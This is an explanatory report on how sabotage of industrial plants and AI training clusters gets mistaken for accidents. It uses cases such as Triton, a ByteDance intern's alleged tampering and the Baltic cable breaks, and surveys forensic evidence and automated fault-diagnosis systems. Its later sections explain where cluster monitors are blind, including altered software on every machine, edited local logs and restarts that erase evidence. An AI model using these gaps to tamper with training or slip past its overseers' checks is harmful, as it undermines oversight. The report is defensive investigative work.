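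A refinery shutdown was blamed on a mechanical failure, and the plant restarted after seven days. Intruders had in fact been in the company's network since at least May and had been tampering with a controller. They seem to have triggered the shutdown by accident.

Who was to blame for the mistake is disputed. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports an account of the June inquiry that Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the later shutdown, gave at a security conference that year. He said that Schneider Electric, the controller's manufacturer, had collected logs, examined the device and attributed the earlier shutdown to a mechanical fault. He thought the company should have investigated what had happened in the plant.

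Schneider gave a different account, saying that its staff had not been on site and that the refinery had removed the controller's main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Disconnecting the processors from power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could test whether they worked but not determine what had been running on them. It found no fault and sent them back. E&E News, however, reports that Schneider specialists did run tests at the refinery before taking the controller away.

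If Schneider is right about the memory, the ordinary procedure for a broken part destroyed the best evidence of an attack. A clean test result should also have been puzzling, because it meant that a working safety controller had stopped a refinery for no known reason. That did not prove an intrusion, since parts can also pass their tests after a temporary fault, but it did not support a mechanical failure either. ByteDance's automatic recovery system also treats a failure as ordinary when every test comes back clean, and tries a plain restart. That is reasonable for a training job, where a mistake usually wastes a few hours. At the refinery, treating the failure as ordinary left intruders in control of equipment meant to prevent explosions and releases of toxic gas.

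Gutmanis said that the attackers ran their programs several times in June and July. On the evening of August 4, six controllers shut down part of the complex. Again, the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant.

This time the refinery suspected a cyberattack, and the investigators looked beyond the controllers. They found unexplained traffic between the office network and the workstations that ran the plant, two systems that should have had little contact. At first nobody could rule out a malicious employee. Then the investigators found the files that became known as Triton, along with much other malware. The refinery was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

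The attackers probably did not want the August shutdown either. Sources told E&E News that the attackers seemed to be trying to keep their access and wait for the right moment. If so, both shutdowns were ordinary failures in the sense that nobody intended them. They came from errors in the attackers' own software, although the intrusion itself was deliberate. An investigator who asked only whether somebody had meant to stop the refinery in June might have correctly answered no and still missed the attack.

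There had been other warnings. The company's antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool, and someone had been connecting to the plant's engineering workstations from the office network. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 traces that the attackers could have left before August 4 and judges that staff had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that staff could have understood the attack in less than ten days if they had followed up on those 14. But the laboratory made its list already knowing that there had been an attack. Staff at the time would have had to pick out the same traces from everything else their systems were reporting, and those who maintained the safety controllers were engineers, not security specialists.

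The refinery recognized the attack about nine weeks after the first shutdown. By then the attackers had been in its network for at least three months, and perhaps for about three years, since Rob Lee, the head of the security company Dragos, says they had been there since 2014. The malware was not fully understood until November 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

### What the cases have in common

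| Case | What the victims saw | First explanation | What exposed the sabotage | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Crashes and loss spikes | Bugs, numerical errors or infrastructure faults | Altered software that a colleague noticed on one machine | About two months (company) or nearly five (former colleagues) |
| fast16 | Probably wrong or disappointing simulation results | Unknown, perhaps a bad design or faulty software | A leaked list, then a copy in a public database | More than 20 years, and not by the victims as far as anyone knows |
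| Triton | A safety controller that tripped for no clear reason | Mechanical failure | A second shutdown involving six controllers | About nine weeks after the first shutdown |

People at ByteDance and Petro Rabigh noticed the trouble at once. Petro Rabigh's refinery stood idle for a week while engineers looked for a cause, and ByteDance had people at three sites watching around the clock. They went wrong because they investigated what had failed, testing the controller or debugging the training job, when the useful evidence was in the login records or the network traffic. People who already believe a part is broken have little reason to look there.

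A recovery also made the wrong explanation more convincing. The fresh download at ByteDance solved the problem in March, and the refinery ran for two months after its restart. Engineers normally take a recovery as a sign that they have fixed the fault, and they are usually right.

The attackers also had access to the means of checking. fast16 spread to the computers that the engineers might have used to repeat a calculation, and the ByteDance intern, if his former colleagues are right, knew what they were going to test next. At Petro Rabigh, the intruders were still in the network while the refinery was being repaired. Schneider recommended moving the system to a more secure arrangement, but Gutmanis objected because doing so during an attack could have exposed administrators' passwords to the compromised machine. More careful routine work would not necessarily have helped these victims.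 They needed a check that the attacker could not reach, such as a test on a computer on another network or a review by people outside the team.

None of the three discoveries came from noticing a statistically unusual number of failures. The ByteDance team had far more failures than expected but still thought the cause was technical, and Petro Rabigh had only two shutdowns.

### The cases nobody found

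A comparison like this can include only sabotage that someone eventually discovered, and those cases are probably not typical. Each was discovered because of an event that might easily not have happened. A ByteDance engineer happened to look at the right file, thieves published an intelligence agency's list, and the Triton attackers made a second mistake. Without the August shutdown, the refinery's records would presumably still list the June shutdown as a mechanical failure.

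Saboteurs who keep going are also more likely to be discovered, because each attempt gives the victim another chance to notice. One who acts once and stops is less likely to end up in the literature. On the former colleagues' account, the March incident at ByteDance shows how little evidence such an attacker would leave. The team knew only that a component had failed and that a new copy of it worked. They connected the failure with sabotage only after finding the intern's files more than four months later. If he had stopped in March, the incident would have remained an unexplained problem with a simple fix.

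For the same reason, the times in the table probably understate how long hidden sabotage lasts. An attack that is still unnoticed after ten years has no time to recognition, so it is left out of any average, as fast16 almost was.

The selection is also biased in the other direction, because these are all cases in which people were fooled. People sometimes identify sabotage quickly, as with the deletion in Beijing, which took less than a day to trace, and a security team that stops an intruder before any damage is done may never publish anything. The three cases therefore cannot show what share of sabotage is mistaken for ordinary failure.

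These cases also can't show how many of the failures that operators record without a cause were sabotage. They do show that competent engineers closely investigating a real problem can work on the wrong explanation for months.

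## When have accidents been suspected as sabotage, and when was the cause never settled?

People also make the opposite mistake and suspect sabotage when there was only an accident. Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell which it was. Three groups of incidents each include examples of both: the repeated damage to Baltic Sea cables by ships' anchors since 2023, a week of technology outages in the United States in November 2026, and North Korea's missile tests of 2016.

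### Four incidents in the Baltic

In October 2023, the container ship Newnew Polar Bear dragged its anchor across a gas pipeline and telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia. Two more cables broke in November 2024, and another ship, the Yi Peng 3, was suspected. On Christmas Day the tanker Eagle S cut five cables, and in January 2025 the cargo ship Vezhen broke one between Latvia and the Swedish island of Gotland. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, said it was "extremely unlikely" that four such incidents could happen in one region in a year without some intent, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Says Odds of Accidental Subsea Cable Damage "Extremely Unlikely"*.

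Her argument depends on how many accidental breaks to expect. Burdette (2024), in *What To Know About Submarine Cable Breaks*, gives a worldwide average of two to four cable breaks a week, mostly from fishing gear, ordinary anchoring and natural disasters. Few make the news unless several cables fail together or the break is in a tense region. Accidents can also break several cables at once, because geography and regulation often confine cables to narrow corridors.

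But a world total doesn't show how many breaks to expect in the Baltic. The four incidents took place over a little more than 15 months, not a year, and roughly 135 to 270 breaks would have occurred worldwide in that time. Dragged anchors cause about 30 percent of cable damage, according to The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*, so they would account for about 40 to 80 of those breaks. If the Baltic normally has 1 percent of the world's anchor damage, the chance of four or more accidents in that period is below 1 percent, and Valtonen is right. If it has 5 percent, the chance is between 14 and 57 percent, and four accidents would be unremarkable.

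The Baltic is busy and much of it is shallow, so its share is probably larger than its size suggests. The world figure counts broken cables, while Valtonen was counting ships. One ship can break several cables, so the expected number of ships is lower than this estimate, which makes the Baltic incidents more surprising. But they are less surprising given that nobody chose the Baltic in advance as the place to count, and a run of accidents in any other crowded, shallow sea would have looked just as strange.

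A better denominator would be the number of times ships cross cables in shallow water, adjusted for the ships' condition. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, sanctions have brought more ships into the Baltic, including a "shadow fleet" of up to 1,000 run-down vessels with obscure owners that carry Russian oil. More ships with worse equipment will drop more anchors by accident, so a prewar baseline would be too low. This explanation is limited, though, because according to The Maritime Executive, the Eagle S was the only one of the four ships identified as part of the shadow fleet.

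Valtonen doubted only that *all* the incidents were accidents, so three accidents and one attack would still fit her claim. She added that even if the Eagle S case turned out to be an accident, it would show how dangerous rusty tankers with inexperienced crews are.

By March 2025, officials from several European countries had come to think the incidents were accidental. They told The Record anonymously that they relied on investigations of particular ships, intelligence assessments and shipping data. According to their briefings, cable faults had not risen out of proportion to traffic. This is the right kind of comparison, but the officials declined to share the figures. The comparison also can't rule out sabotage by an individual ship, since one deliberate case among a handful of accidents would barely change the rate.

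Swedish prosecutors released the Vezhen after a week, having concluded that weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship had caused the break.

Critics thought the officials had misunderstood ships. A German navy captain argued that the anchor and chain of a ship like the Eagle S weigh more than 100 tonnes, and that dragging them takes so much engine power and makes so much noise that it is hard to see how a crew could fail to notice for 100 kilometers. One official replied that some captains do notice, but would rather not argue with the crew about going out to the bow in bad weather. A very long drag does not prove intent either. The International Cable Protection Committee, a non-profit, cited a ship that dragged its anchor for about 180 miles in 2008 and damaged six cables.

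The committee also said that the crew of a large ship with the bridge far back may not immediately notice an anchor dropping into deep water. This explanation fits the Eagle S less well, because the ship was in shallow water and lost speed.

### The Eagle S

Finnish officials suspected deliberate damage when armed officers boarded the Eagle S by helicopter. According to the Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025), prosecutors later charged the ship's captain and two other officers with intentionally neglecting their duties while knowing what was likely to happen. The charges did not include any claim that the men wanted to cut cables or were acting on orders.

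The prosecutors themselves put forward detailed evidence for an accident. They said the anchor fell because the equipment holding it was worn out. The brake on the anchor winch was in poor condition. A worn latch on the chain stopper was held down by a fastening too weak for the load, and a corroded pin in that fastening snapped. The last safeguard, a steel cable, had rusted, and someone had attached it to the wrong part of the ship.

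At about 12:26 p.m. the anchor hit Estlink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The ship's speed and engine revolutions had dropped sharply. At 3:20 p.m. the Finnish authorities called to ask about the anchors, and two of the ship's officers answered that both were up and secured. The ship went on and cut four telecommunications cables between 6:04 and 6:44 p.m. The crew raised the chain at about 6:50 p.m. on Finnish orders, after the ship had dragged the anchor for about 90 kilometers.

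The officers said they hadn't known and had answered the question in good faith. According to them, the chief engineer had blamed the loss of speed on mechanical trouble, the weather was bad, and the anchor had not been lowered since they left port. The mechanical trouble may have been an excuse, but if the officers were telling the truth, they made the same mistake as the ByteDance team and the refinery engineers, who also attributed a real symptom to an ordinary fault and looked no further.

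The District Court never decided which, because it dismissed the case on October 3, 2025, after finding that Finnish criminal law did not apply. The cables lay outside Finland's territorial waters. There, under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the country whose flag the ship flies or the accused person's own country may prosecute crew members over a collision or other "incident of navigation". EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that the court treated the dragging and all the damage as one such incident. Only the Cook Islands, Georgia or India could therefore prosecute.

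On August 27, 2026, the Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed most of this ruling. It accepted that the anchor's first drop could have been an accident, which Finland could not have prosecuted, according to Martin (2026), in *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. But after the call at 3:20 p.m., the crew had given false information about the anchors and sailed on for more than three hours, and the court held that this was no longer an accident in the treaty's sense. It sent the case back to the District Court for a trial on the facts, but the three men had already left Finland.

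Most of the money at stake is for damage done before the call, which may have been an accident. Estlink 2 was by far the most expensive loss, and the anchor had cut it almost three hours before the call. Its owners were claiming about €105 million in repairs and lost income, while Elisa, the telecommunications company that owned two of the other cables, was claiming about €287,000. Finland can more clearly prosecute the conduct after the call, but that conduct did much less expensive damage.

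The question of whether the Eagle S incident was sabotage therefore has no single answer, because the anchor drop, the failure to investigate, the false reply and the decision to sail on each need their own explanation. A training run could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a storage fault starts to damage checkpoints, and an engineer with a grudge finds out, tells colleagues the storage is fine and lets the run continue. An investigator who traced the first damaged checkpoint to its cause would correctly find an accidental hardware fault, and could easily stop there without discovering the engineer's lie.

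### The outages of November 2026

The American outages raised suspicion because so many important systems failed within a week. According to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), Microsoft's Exchange Online went down for nearly a day on Thursday, November 12, leaving 450 million users without email. The next day, a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led airlines to cancel more than 12,000 flights. United Airlines, Apple and the bank JPMorgan Chase also had trouble, and on November 17 the National Security Agency lost NSANet, the internal network its staff use to exchange classified information.

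There was some reason to suspect sabotage. International Business Times' *Cyber Experts Mostly Blame Interconnected Systems and AI 'Patching' For Outages* (2026) notes that Iran and others had attacked American infrastructure before. A capable attacker might well target email, aviation and intelligence.

Two of the organizations gave specific explanations. Microsoft blamed two separate bugs in its network software, one that had gone undetected for three months and another that had appeared only the day before. The FAA traced its failure to a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Specific explanations like these are better evidence than a general denial because the organization's own engineers, and perhaps outside auditors, could contradict the details. The NSA outage is harder to judge. Officials said it was a technical problem and not a cyberattack, but they did not specify the cause, and outsiders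 can't inspect a classified network.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said officials had looked very closely at the other outages and ruled out cyberattacks. He thought they happened because companies were patching software on a much larger scale than before. AI models have found thousands of vulnerabilities in recent months, and administrators rushing to fix them have less time to check what a fix might break. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the cases "individually unrelated".

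Clayton and Mullin can both be right. If everyone is patching in a hurry, every organization's baseline risk of failure rises, and more of them will fail in the same week without any one outage causing another. A driver bug raised the baseline in Meta's clusters in the same way. But hurried patching explains some of the outages better than others. A bug that had been in Microsoft's network for three months is not obviously the result of last-minute work, and nothing in the FAA's account of a faulty router suggests that a patch was involved.

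The cluster may also have looked larger than it was. United's outage lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights, and in another week it might have been a local story. Once reporters and the public are looking for a pattern, they include small failures they would otherwise have ignored.

### North Korea's missiles, 2016

North Korea tested its Musudan intermediate-range missile eight times in 2016, and seven of the tests failed. In March 2017, David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile program, hoping to spoil launches in their first seconds. Many North Korean missiles then exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea.

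Sanger and Broad's report is good evidence that the United States was trying to cause the failures, but much weaker evidence that it succeeded. They quoted experts who thought that manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence could explain the failures.

Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on North Korea's weapons, made the skeptical case in Foreign Policy that April. Most of the missiles North Korea had fired in recent years had worked. The failures were concentrated in new designs, where an engineer would expect them. The Musudan had never flown before April 2016, and North Korea launched six in about ten weeks, which left little time between attempts to work out what had gone wrong.

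But an attacker would also concentrate on new designs, because those are the ones worth delaying and their failures attract the least suspicion. The pattern Lewis described would be expected from either sabotage or ordinary failure, so it does little to distinguish between them.

The number of failures doesn't help much either, because nobody knows how often the Musudan would have failed without interference. For a mature missile that fails one time in ten, seven or more failures in eight launches would happen by chance less than once in a million series of tests. For a hurried new design that fails 70 percent of the time, it would happen in about one series in four, and at 80 percent, in half of them. A missile with no earlier flights has no record to show which of these rates applies. Investigators face the same difficulty, to a lesser degree, with the newest AI chips.

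Later events did not settle the dispute. In 2017 North Korea successfully flew a new intermediate-range missile and then its first intercontinental ones, using a different engine from the Musudan's. These successes are consistent with the skeptics' view that the Musudan's engine had been the problem all along, but also with sabotage that ended because the new design, and perhaps new suppliers, cut off the Americans' access.

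### What changed people's minds

In the Baltic, physical evidence has been the most useful in settling individual cases, and it has not always supported an accident. On December 31, 2025, the cargo ship Fitburg, sailing from St. Petersburg to Israel, dragged an anchor chain and the shank of its anchor for about 130 kilometers and damaged two telecommunications cables. The case resembled that of the Eagle S, but the Fitburg's anchor lock worked, and the Helsinki court was satisfied that the anchor had been up when the ship left port, according to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026). The drag mark on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russian waters, and the court concluded that someone must have lowered the anchor before the ship left them.

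On November 5, 2026, the Finnish court convicted the captain and the boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor, of aggravated sabotage. It sentenced the captain to three and a half years in prison and the boatswain to two years and ten months. Both denied wrongdoing, and the captain's lawyer announced an appeal, as gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports. Prosecutors had not claimed that the captain ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain helped to lower it. The court found that both must have known the anchor was down and had let the ship carry on. It has still not been established who lowered the anchor or on whose instructions.

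The Fitburg verdict weakens any general assumption that Baltic anchor damage is accidental. But it doesn't show that Valtonen was right about the four ships, because the Fitburg wasn't one of them.

Physical evidence did not settle whether someone on the Newnew Polar Bear had dropped its anchor on purpose. Investigators found a trail of more than 50 miles on the seabed, recovered the anchor and knew which ship had lost it. China did not cooperate with Finland's investigation, and Hong Kong, where the ship was registered, prosecuted the captain itself. On November 18, 2026, a month before the trial, prosecutors there dropped the criminal damage charge because they reportedly could not find key witnesses. The captain, whose lawyers called the damage accidental, was fined about $500 for two lesser offences. In *A Tale of Two Undersea Cables Sabotages*, Mok (2026) considers this a convenient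 way to close the case. It may have been, but witnesses become hard to find after three years, and the dropped charge is not evidence of either sabotage or an accident.

Officials seem to have found baselines more persuasive than the public did, which is unsurprising because the officials did not publish the numbers. Some critics suspected that fear of a wider conflict with Russia had influenced the intelligence assessments. That is possible, since a government that calls an incident sabotage comes under pressure to respond. But governments that wanted tougher action against the shadow fleet had a motive to call the incidents sabotage, and in either case a motive for reaching a conclusion does not make it wrong. In January 2025, NATO's members expressed concern about damage to undersea infrastructure, whether "negligent or malicious", and condemned sabotage without saying whether the recent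 incidents were examples of it.

In the American outages, most of the assurances that there had been no attack came from officials and the affected companies, who had the logs but also had reasons to play down an attack. Microsoft and the FAA could at least name a specific cause, such as a bug or a router problem. Nobody has publicly identified a similarly specific cause for the Musudan missile failures. Only North Korea could examine most of the wreckage and the factories, only the United States knows which launches it tried to disrupt, and neither government has published what it knows.

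## What evidence points to a deliberate cause?

Unlike outside analysts of the Musudan tests, the operator of a training cluster has the failed machines, the software and the logs. Several kinds of evidence in them can point to sabotage. Each kind also appears after ordinary failures, so an investigator has to know the innocent explanations.

### Failures that follow a job or a person

A defective chip usually causes problems for whoever is using it. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, report on 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, during which a monitoring system found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 GPUs. The researchers could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it first happened.

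If failures instead follow one job, team or user from machine to machine, a hardware fault is less likely. A saboteur targeting a particular colleague or model would produce this pattern, as the ByteDance intern did. But a bug in the team's own code would too, and such bugs are common. Wan and colleagues traced 62 crashes from invalid memory access in one month of ByteDance's large jobs, and found that 41 were caused by the engineers' code.

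Shared equipment can be misleading in the same way. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a slowdown at the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba that went away when engineers removed the slow machines, then soon came back. The cause was a bug in the network cards, not a fault in the network switches. The bug cut the cards' speed sharply after a few congestion warnings in a row. The job's traffic kept triggering it, so the slowdown followed the job even though the fault was in the cards.

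Comparing teams helps narrow down the cause. If two teams run the same code with similar data and settings, and only one team's jobs fail no matter which machines they run on, neither a bug nor a bad machine explains the difference well.

### Failures that disappear on a clean copy

Investigators can rerun the failing job with a fresh copy of its software on different machines. If it works, something was wrong with the old software or the old machines, and they have to change one at a time to find out which.

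| Old software on other machines | Clean software on the old machines | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | The old copy of the software |
| Works | Fails | The old machines, including their firmware |
| Fails | Fails | Something both tests share, such as the data, storage or network |
| Works | Works | A fault that comes and goes, or one that needs the old software and machines together |

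These results show where the fault is, but not whether someone put it there. A bad copy of the software may have been tampered with or corrupted during download, and a bad machine may have altered firmware or a worn chip.

A single successful rerun also means little when a fault comes and goes. Lei and colleagues ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, engineers would need about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault again.

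Some faults appear only at full scale. One Alibaba job on 1,500 GPUs failed repeatedly, but the failure disappeared whenever engineers split the machines into smaller groups. Dong and colleagues traced it to a network switch that was silently dropping packets larger than 1 kilobyte. Traffic in the smaller tests had not passed through that switch, and the automatic network probes had missed the fault because their packets were only 64 bytes. An investigator who stopped after the first clean rerun could have wrongly suspected the original machines or software.

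Other faults never reappear. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's engineers could not reproduce 7.4 percent of the performance problems they studied over nine months. Customers often kept their code confidential, so the engineers had to try to recreate the problem with a similar public model.

### Failures that change during debugging

A fault that seems to move or change its symptoms whenever engineers get close to finding it could be the work of a saboteur who is following the investigation. The intern's former colleagues at ByteDance allege that he did this.

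Guan and colleagues have found that a performance problem in a training job always persists until someone fixes it, because every training step repeats the same operations and neither broken hardware nor buggy code repairs itself. A slowdown that stopped by itself and came back in another form would therefore be strange.

This rule doesn't apply to silent data corruption. Lei and colleagues found that the time between errors on a faulty GPU ranged from seconds to days. One GPU with a memory fault passed every test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

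Debugging can also change a fault by accident. Guan and colleagues describe a robotics job that hung because of a line meant only to print debugging information. It read from an array spread across many GPUs, which triggered a communication step that some of the machines never joined. Adding or deleting a line like that would make the hang appear or disappear.

Timing can help distinguish sabotage from ordinary failure. A test can affect a faulty chip or a bug only once engineers start running it. If the failures repeatedly change after a planning meeting but before anyone has touched the cluster, the investigator should ask who knew about the plan.

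### Altered software

Investigators can compare the code, configuration and firmware on each machine with the versions that the company approved. They usually compare hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file changes. A saboteur who makes a machine fail by altering its software leaves a mismatch. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the safety controllers at the Saudi refinery shut down the plant in August 2017 after the code on their redundant processors failed a comparison.

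Healthy clusters also have mismatched settings and software. When Alibaba moved servers from one kind of service to another, some old settings stayed active, because parts such as network cards let engineers overwrite settings but not reset them. In another Alibaba case, a newly added server was running an outdated monitoring program, which failed to report a dead network card. An investigator could have suspected someone of tampering with the monitoring.

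A software change around the time of a failure is weak evidence of a deliberate cause. ByteDance's engineers save up non-urgent code changes and apply them at the next failure, or after 24 hours if nothing fails, so changes and failures normally happen together. However, the company keeps every change in a database, so an investigator can check whether a particular change was recorded.

The altered software's behavior is often more revealing than its mismatch with the approved version. A low voltage setting may be left over from an old version, but a program that looks for one colleague's jobs and stops them has no obvious innocent purpose. It is about the strongest evidence of sabotage an investigator could find. Its effects still have to match the failures, because malicious code that never ran didn't cause them. Even software that matches the approved version may have been tampered with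 before it was approved.

### Access records and missing logs

Someone who interferes with a job by hand has to be connected to the machine, so access records may show the same account active before each failure. But this pattern can be innocent, because engineers log in when things are failing. Even an engineer who has nothing to do with the failures will be logged in for many of them by chance. Someone logged in for 50 hours a week would be online for about 16 of the 54 interruptions that a run like Llama 3's has in an average week.

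The order of logins and failures matters more than their overlap. Logins that regularly come shortly before a failure are more suspicious than logins that come after it, especially if the same person's other logins were not followed by failures. Guan and colleagues found that the clocks on different servers can disagree by about 10 milliseconds even when software synchronizes them. That is too little to change the recorded order of a login and a crash several minutes apart, but it can reverse the apparent order of events within a training step.

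Investigators also need records of which programs were running or scheduled. The engineer in Beijing who deleted another department's files, for example, had gone home while his command was still running. A login record identifies only an account, which someone other than its owner may have used.

A saboteur may try to remove these records, so a gap in the logs at the critical time is another warning sign. But logs have gaps for many ordinary reasons. A full disk can't store new log entries, and full disks caused 5 percent of the incidents Wan and colleagues counted. A job that hangs may write nothing for 30 or 60 minutes, until a timeout ends it. Companies also delete old data to save space. In one of Guan and colleagues' case studies, a chart covers only 16 of the job's 3,072 processes because the cluster had destroyed the data from the rest.

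Altered logs are harder to explain as an accident than missing ones. A crash can lose the last few entries before the machine saves them, but it doesn't normally remove a few lines from the middle. If a central copy contains entries that the machine's own log lacks, somebody may have edited the local copy.

### Physical traces

A broken seal, an unfamiliar device or a cable in the wrong socket may show that someone with access to the building interfered with the equipment, but repairs leave similar traces. Dong and colleagues list wiring mistakes made during repairs among the causes of failed jobs at Alibaba.

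They also describe a new cluster where network links failed 10 to 20 times as often as normal. Any count of failures would show an increase that large, and inspectors would have found dirt in the optical connectors. But the dirt came from construction work that was still going on in the data center while technicians installed the servers and cables. Construction would have been a much weaker explanation if only the links used by one project had been dirty.

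Hardware faults can leave a recognizable pattern in the results too. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues found wrong values at regular intervals in a large table of numbers. They traced the errors to a single unit of the chip, which failed only during one type of matrix calculation. A pattern like this points to a defective circuit and makes altered training code less likely. It doesn't rule out tampering with the chip's voltage or cooling, because the weakest circuit might fail first under those conditions.

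### How automated diagnosis finds the faulty part

Manual investigation is slow. Wang cites a study of production clusters in which engineers took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to find a faulty machine. Companies have therefore automated much of the work.

Most of the automated systems compare machines that should behave alike. Each GPU has counterparts doing the same work in the other copies of the model. Llama 3's training run had 128 copies. SCOUT, the system Wang describes, looks for the GPU that differs from the majority of its counterparts. If the job hangs, a separate program that is still running compares how far each GPU got. To find a slow GPU or a silent error, SCOUT has the counterparts repeat the same piece of work and compares their times or results, so it doesn't need the correct result in advance.

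This method assumes that only a minority of the machines are faulty, so it would miss altered software or a bad update that reached all of them.

Alibaba's Aegis system counts the communication operations that each GPU starts and finishes. When a job stops, a GPU that has started fewer operations than the others probably failed while computing. If all the GPUs started the same operation but one has unfinished transfers, Aegis checks the network connections involved.

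ByteRobust, the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, works through a series of steps that become slower and more thorough:

1. It checks the GPUs, network and operating system every few seconds, and removes a machine with a clear fault.
2. If the cause isn't clear, it stops the job and runs diagnostic tests.
3. If the tests find nothing, it tries a plain restart and then an earlier version of the engineers' code.
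4. If that doesn't help, it divides the machines into groups in two different ways and repeats part of the training in each group. The faulty machine should be the one that belongs to the failing group both times.

Across 19 large jobs, removing a machine after the first check solved 32.5 percent of failures, and only 1.2 percent needed the last step, the group test. Errors in the software that runs calculations on the GPUs took an average of 93 seconds to fix. Invalid numerical results took about 71 minutes because a corrupted calculation is much harder to locate.

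Two newer systems, ByteDance's *Mycroft* (2025) and *CCL-D* (2026), also monitor communication between GPUs. Guan and colleagues' system, EROICA, spends about 20 seconds recording how each process in a slow job uses its time, and looks for processes that behave differently from the rest or from what engineers expect.

| System | Where it was used | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust | A ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs | Productive training took up to 97% of a three-month run |
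| Alibaba's Aegis | Alibaba's own model training | Diagnosed nearly all failures without taking machines away for separate tests, up from 77% |
| Mycroft | ByteDance's production clusters | Detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and named the responsible GPU within 20 seconds in 60% |
| CCL-D | A 4,000-GPU cluster for a year | Located the affected GPU within 6 minutes |
| EROICA | Alibaba clusters with about 100,000 GPUs | Explained 78 of 80 serious slowdowns that older tools had not |

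These results are good for keeping a cluster running, but they measure how well the systems find what to replace or repair. Dong and colleagues state that Aegis locates the faulty device so that training can continue, and leaves the root cause for others to investigate later. One of ByteRobust's design principles is to "prioritize rapid isolation, not precise localization." The "root cause" in these papers is usually a GPU, a network link or a piece of code, and an investigation of sabotage would have to start from that finding.

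In *SIGMA* (2025), AI agents diagnose a failure by proposing a cause, testing it and trying another if the evidence doesn't fit. *SIGMA* treats their final answer as a hypothesis until feedback from the real system confirms it. However, a successful repair confirms only that the agents found the right part, not whether someone tampered with it. The agents also draw their first guess from a store of known failure modes, so they are unlikely to consider tampering unless the store includes it.

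### What it costs to keep the evidence

Quick recovery often destroys evidence. A restart clears the machine's memory, including any malicious program that was running only there. Reimaging, which overwrites a disk with a standard copy, removes altered files and local logs. Sending a part back to the vendor takes away the firmware and any physical traces, and the vendor normally tests whether the part works, not whether someone tampered with it. If the manufacturer's account is right, the refinery lost the memory of its safety controller in roughly this way.

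Operators do these things because idle clusters are expensive. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price in November 2026 of $5.45 per GPU-hour for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for chips released from 2020 to 2023. At those prices, stopping 100,000 GPUs for a day would cost about $13 million with the newest chips or $3.8 million with the older ones. A company that owns its GPUs or rents them in bulk would probably pay less, but these figures leave out the cost of finishing the model late.

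No operator will pay $13 million to investigate every strange crash, but preserving evidence rarely requires stopping the whole cluster. The operator can replace the suspect server with a spare, continue the run and examine the server later. At the same price per GPU-hour, keeping one eight-GPU server out of use for 30 days costs about $31,000, as much as stopping all 100,000 GPUs for three and a half minutes.

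Setting aside every failed machine would take more servers out of use, but not a prohibitive number. If engineers had removed a machine after a third of Llama 3's 54 weekly interruptions, they would have set aside about 18 a week. Holding each one for a week would have kept about 0.9 percent of the servers out of use, and some of those would have been waiting for repairs anyway.

Preserving evidence conflicts more seriously with continuing training when the whole job needs the suspect part, such as the storage system or the main network, or when altered software may be on every machine. Investigators can't isolate the problem and keep training in these cases. Halting for an hour to copy the evidence would cost about $545,000, and someone has to decide quickly whether the suspicion justifies it.

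The evidence may also belong to several organizations. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a cluster of only 504 GPUs whose operation involved five parties. A cloud customer may hold the training code while the provider holds the hardware records, and either could delete its part during routine cleanup. The parties would need to agree by contract, in advance, which records each must keep and for how long.

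### What has to be in place beforehand

Logs are useful only if the people under suspicion could not have changed them. Each machine should immediately send its log entries to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit old ones. The cluster's administrators shouldn't control that system. If each entry also includes a hash of the one before it, checking the hashes will reveal any later change.

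*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster at the link between the data center and the outside world. Tampering with a server would not alter a record made at that link. The record could help reveal an intruder who sends commands from outside the data center, but it would miss an insider whose traffic never leaves the cluster.

Signed software makes unauthorized changes easier to find. The company attaches a digital signature to each approved version, and machines refuse to run anything without a valid one. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that verifiably records how a model was trained, and suggests adding hashes of the training system's own code to guard against unauthorized changes. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals mainly with hidden backdoors in models, recommends saving a snapshot at every training step, keeping tamper-proof copies of the data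 and requiring several people to approve a model before its release. These precautions would also give someone investigating sabotage trustworthy records for comparison.

*AI Integrity* also warns that training is non-deterministic, which makes it difficult to audit. If repeating a step gives slightly different numbers each time, a small difference is not evidence of sabotage. This variation is what Hendrycks and colleagues meant by cover for cyberattacks, but engineers can remove some of it. When ByteDance's engineers restart a job to improve its code, they sometimes repeat several steps and check that the loss matches the earlier values bit for bit. The monitoring system that Lei and colleagues built also depends on repeatable calculations, and it slowed production training by only 0.86 percent. When calculations are repeatable, an unexplained difference is worth investigating, although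 it may still come from a bad chip or a bug.

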